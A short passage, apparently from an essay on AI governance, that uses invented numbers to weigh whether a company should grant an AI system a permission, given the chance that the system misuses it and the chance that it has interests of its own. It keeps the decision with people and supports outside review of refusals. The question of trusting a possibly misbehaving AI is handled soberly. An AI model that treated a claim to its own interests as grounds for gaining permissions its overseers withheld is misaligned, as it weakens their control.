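If G is 10 and H is 1,000, the permission is worth granting only if p is below about 1.0%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the system has interests, and that refusing a trustworthy system would harm it by the equivalent of 10. This adds 2 to G and raises the limit on p to about 1.2%. If H were only 10, the same addition would raise the limit from 50% to about 55%.

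With these invented numbers, the system's possible interests are little reason to take large risks with other people's safety. They matter more for permissions whose misuse would do little harm. They are also another reason for the company to have someone else review its refusals, because a system that is refused a permission can't show that the refusal was a mistake unless somebody tests it.
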